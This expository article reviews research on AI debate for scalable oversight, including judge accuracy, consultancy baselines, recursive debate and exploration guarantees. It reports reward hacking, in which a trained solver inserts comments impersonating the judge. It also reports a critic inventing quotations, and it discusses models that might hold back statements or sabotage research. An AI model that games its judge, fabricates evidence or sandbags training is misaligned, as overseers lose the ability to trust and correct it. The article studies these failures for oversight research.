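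In the version of consultancy that Michael and colleagues introduced, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half of the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who always sides with the consultant scores 50%, and so does a judge who sides with it 90% of the time whatever it argues. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an AI judge in one prominent experiment behaved much like that. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would give anyway, so the baseline is harder to beat. A judge who always sides with the model then scores as well as the model, but catches none of its errors.

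Many experiments also hid the story from the judge, as in the study with the New York University debate team. A single quotation could often settle a dispute, and a judge with the same text could have found the passage too. These experiments mainly measure how well debate brings evidence to someone who lacks it. They are much weaker tests of whether a debater can find a faulty step in a long argument when everyone has the same information.

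The results from 2024 fit this distinction. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories hidden from the judges and found that the judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found the same after training a Llama model to debate, but no such gain with consultancy. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which the judge lacked ability rather than access to a text. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

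### One objection does most of the work

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid no information from the judge. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. Both then argued for their positions in two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. The baseline was open consultancy, also with two rounds of speeches.

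The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. If a proposer solves 74% of the problems, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of about 42%. The last column of the table gives the gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in percentage points.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain |
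| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant, and the first shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. Extra computation does not seem to explain the improvement, at least for the programming problems, since a second consultant did not close the gap.

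Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic had almost no such advantage, and the judges also became less careful. Under consultancy, gpt-oss 20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. After hearing a critic, the model did so in only 16% to 31% and otherwise tended to summarise what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the theorems do assume that the judge checks the disputed step.

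The rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening position reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The tasks may partly explain this. If the critic names an input for which a program gives the wrong output, the judge can work through that input without further argument, so the relevant part of the tree is only one layer deep.

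### When a third statement helps

Elasky and colleagues used models without further training, so they could not see what happens when debaters train against a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition-style mathematics problems. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge, a smaller model kept fixed during training, voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share r of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r.

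When Alice trained without Bob, she soon learned to fool the judge, a failure known as reward hacking, by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and at 60% nearly all of them did. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near that level. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so Bob's one objection closed about 45% of the gap between training without him and training with the key.

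The researchers also let Alice reply to Bob, for three statements in total, but this showed no advantage in preliminary experiments with the normal judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable with three statements, less reliable with two and least reliable with one. Training with three statements under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with two under the normal judge.

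More layers helped in this case, but the debaters did not narrow the dispute step by step. With the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice replied with her own accusations in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues call the result a tentative positive sign, but say this behaviour was not what they had hoped for.

One reason may be that the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, and a faulty solution can still end in the right number. Even after confirming Bob's objection, the judge therefore has to work out the answer independently, whereas in the theory the judge can stop after checking one step.

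Bob also needed a word limit. Without one, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error.

### Five turns of arguing, or of trying to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the models should be opponents. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its answer for five turns. In the cooperative condition, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. They stopped when they agreed, or after five turns.

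The judges were the small models GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, which answered correctly 19.6% of the time on their own. Their accuracy was 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after a cooperative discussion. It was 57.0% when the two debaters wrote their arguments separately and never responded to each other.

One of the two answers was always right, so choosing at random would have scored 50%. On average, then, five turns of debate did not help these judges decide which side to believe. Always siding with the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the three formats, although a real judge might not know which model is stronger.

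For one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers also varied the judge. On average, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with cooperation than with debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate. Stronger judges may be able to use a dispute that only confuses weaker ones. The researchers left out the other pair because the judges hardly differed in ability on its questions, so this pattern comes from a single pair.

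The cooperative format also leaves the judge little to decide. The models agreed in at least 96% of the discussions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. But debate is supposed to guard against dishonest models, and if one persuades the other, the judge never hears an objection.

### Recursive debate with small models

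None of the experiments above split a claim into subclaims, but Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to do this in prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to withstand obfuscated arguments. The claims were about answers to questions on long stories. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters proposed the subclaims and estimated their probabilities, and a stronger commercial model checked the subclaims that were not split further.

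The models learned very little. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version went two layers deep. The first subclaim did not represent the original claim, the second had no direct connection to the first, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not match what training can learn, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their experiment can hardly separate these two explanations. The smallest prover was updated only every fifth iteration, and training ran for at most 100 iterations. That is about 20 updates, which could by itself explain why the prover changed so little. The 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 iterations.

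The judge was also much more capable than the debaters, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. The estimator learned from the checker's verdicts on individual subclaims instead of from the debate's rewards, which gave it information that it wouldn't have in the theory. Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow to save computation and did not measure obfuscation. Their result shows that small models struggle to produce a usable decomposition, but it doesn't show what a capable, dishonest debater could hide in a deep tree.

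### Does accuracy decay after a few turns?

Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that models "can't get beyond a couple of turns" of slightly adversarial reasoning before their accuracy declines and the exchange breaks down, though he gave no figures for the decline. He said people can debate for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points. He therefore thought current experiments did not yet resemble debates between superintelligent systems, which he said would not have this problem.

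A direct test would track accuracy turn by turn through a long adversarial debate. The nearest example is an older study, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which copies of GPT-3.5 debated hidden stories for up to five rounds while another copy judged. In the basic version, the judge often gave both answers a probability near 50% and nearly always requested another round. It became more decisive only in the fifth round, when it was reminded that no more would follow. Evidence does not seem to have accumulated from round to round, though accuracy did not clearly decline either.

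Results are clearer for cooperative discussions. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), AI agents turn practical problems into mathematical optimisation problems and discuss one another's attempts, without a weaker judge. On one benchmark, a single round of discussion raised accuracy from 54.1% to 79.3%. Two further rounds added little on most benchmarks, though they helped on a complex one and could lower accuracy on simpler ones.

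*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) offers an explanation for this pattern in groups that settle on an answer by majority vote. In its model, the gains grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to ten helps about as much as going from ten to a hundred. Meanwhile, the agents read more and more of the same text and start to make the same mistakes, which makes their votes less useful. As a result, accuracy can peak early and then decline.

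Accuracy also fell in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. On disputed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 started with the right answer 63.6% of the time and GPT-4o did in the remaining cases. After they tried to agree, the judges were right only about 38% of the time. The two models had often agreed on the wrong answer. GPT-4o switched sides 86% of the time when it could, and more than a third of its switches were from a right answer to a wrong one.

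People may benefit more from several turns of debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate, 57.6% after reading one, and about 50% after consultancy.

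Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Every debate had six statements, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have gained as much from two.

These measurements support part of Irving's remark. The first exchange usually brings most of the benefit, and longer discussions sometimes lower accuracy. But accuracy fell most clearly when the models were trying to agree, and the third statement in the DeepMind experiment helped. None of the experiments ran for dozens of turns, and most of the models were older than the ones Irving had in mind.

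### Objections that training never finds

A model learns to make a good objection only if it tries that objection during training and wins with it. Suppose Bob can refute a false argument with a single statement that he has a 1% chance of making. In 100,000 training debates on such arguments, he would make it about 1,000 times, which is often enough to learn from. If the refutation needs the right statement on two successive turns, each with a 1% chance, it would appear about ten times. If it needs three, there is only about a 10% chance that it appears even once, and Bob gets no reward for finding just the first two. The number of training debates needed to find a refutation therefore grows exponentially with its depth, as does the size of the tree.

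If Bob never finds the winning objection during training, his rewards are the same as they would be if Alice's argument were sound. The judge may then take Bob's silence as evidence for Alice, even though he is silent because he never learned the objection.

Lechner and colleagues describe a formal version of the difficulty. If the judge will accept the opponent's arguments whatever the critic says, the critic loses every time. The worst case is therefore T losses in T debates under every strategy, so a critic that tries only to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to prefer a good strategy to a useless one. A better measure is regret, which compares what a debater earned with what a better strategy would have earned against the same opponent. Calculating regret would require knowing how well the untried objections would have done.

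Chen and colleagues' 2023 paper is mainly about keeping regret low in games with a huge number of possible moves. If a statement is n bits long, a debater has N = 2^n statements to choose from. After T debates, its regret is

max_k Σ_t [u_t(k) − u_t(x_t)],

where x_t is the statement that it made in debate t, and u_t(k) is the reward, between 0 and 1, that statement k would have earned there. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Standard methods have to consider all N statements in every debate, which is impossible for sentences of ordinary length.

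The paper therefore gives each debater an oracle that finds the best statement against everything the opponent has done so far. This is not enough, because a debater who always makes the statement that would have worked best in the past is predictable, and the opponent can prepare for it. In general, an efficient method with such an oracle cannot guarantee regret below the order of √N, where N is the number of possible statements. For statements of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, √N is around 10^150.

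Adding random noise to the past rewards before consulting the oracle makes the debater harder to predict. Leaving out constant factors, the regret then grows as √(T ln N), so the average regret per debate falls as √(ln N / T). For 1,000-bit statements, ln N is about 693, so reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes on the order of 69,000 debates. Doubling the length of the statements doubles this number instead of squaring it.

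The number of debates need not be exponential, but the paper counts each call to the oracle as one step, even though the oracle has to find the best of 2^1,000 statements. The exponential search may just have moved into the oracle. A language model is a poor substitute for such an oracle because it mostly produces statements to which it already assigns high probability.

In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the researchers imitated the noise by slightly changing the reported rewards and letting the debaters choose their words more randomly. With both changes, judges chose the right answer significantly more often than in the basic version (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). This was the best of three variants, tested on 100 questions, so the result is only weak evidence that randomness helps debaters find better arguments.

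A weak opponent can also hide a debater's faults. Irving said in the June interview that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns bad habits that work against that opponent but lose badly to a strong player. Training both debaters together should help. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn alongside Alice helped little or not at all compared with having no critic.

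They also let Alice and Bob play against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Both improved at first, but Bob may have stopped after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%. Their results would level off like this if they had found their best strategies, but also if they had stopped discovering new ones. In a separate test with the correct verdicts as training data, Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth, so his early plateau was not simply a failure to notice errors.

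Developers who want to rely on debate would need a way to rule out unexplored objections. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, includes this requirement by calling for debate training with exploration guarantees, meaning good grounds to believe that training has not missed strategies that are much better. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research. Elasky and colleagues list exploration among the argument's assumptions, but they did not test it.

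Such a guarantee would be hard to obtain by testing. Developers could plant errors and count how often Bob finds them, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, but this tests only for the kinds of error they thought to plant. A dishonest model might also avoid certain statements on purpose so that training can't reward them.

Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of that last problem by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. She must have sometimes given right answers despite the instruction, because training can only reward answers that occur. A model that had learned to hold back might never give any right answers, and the researchers left that case to future work.
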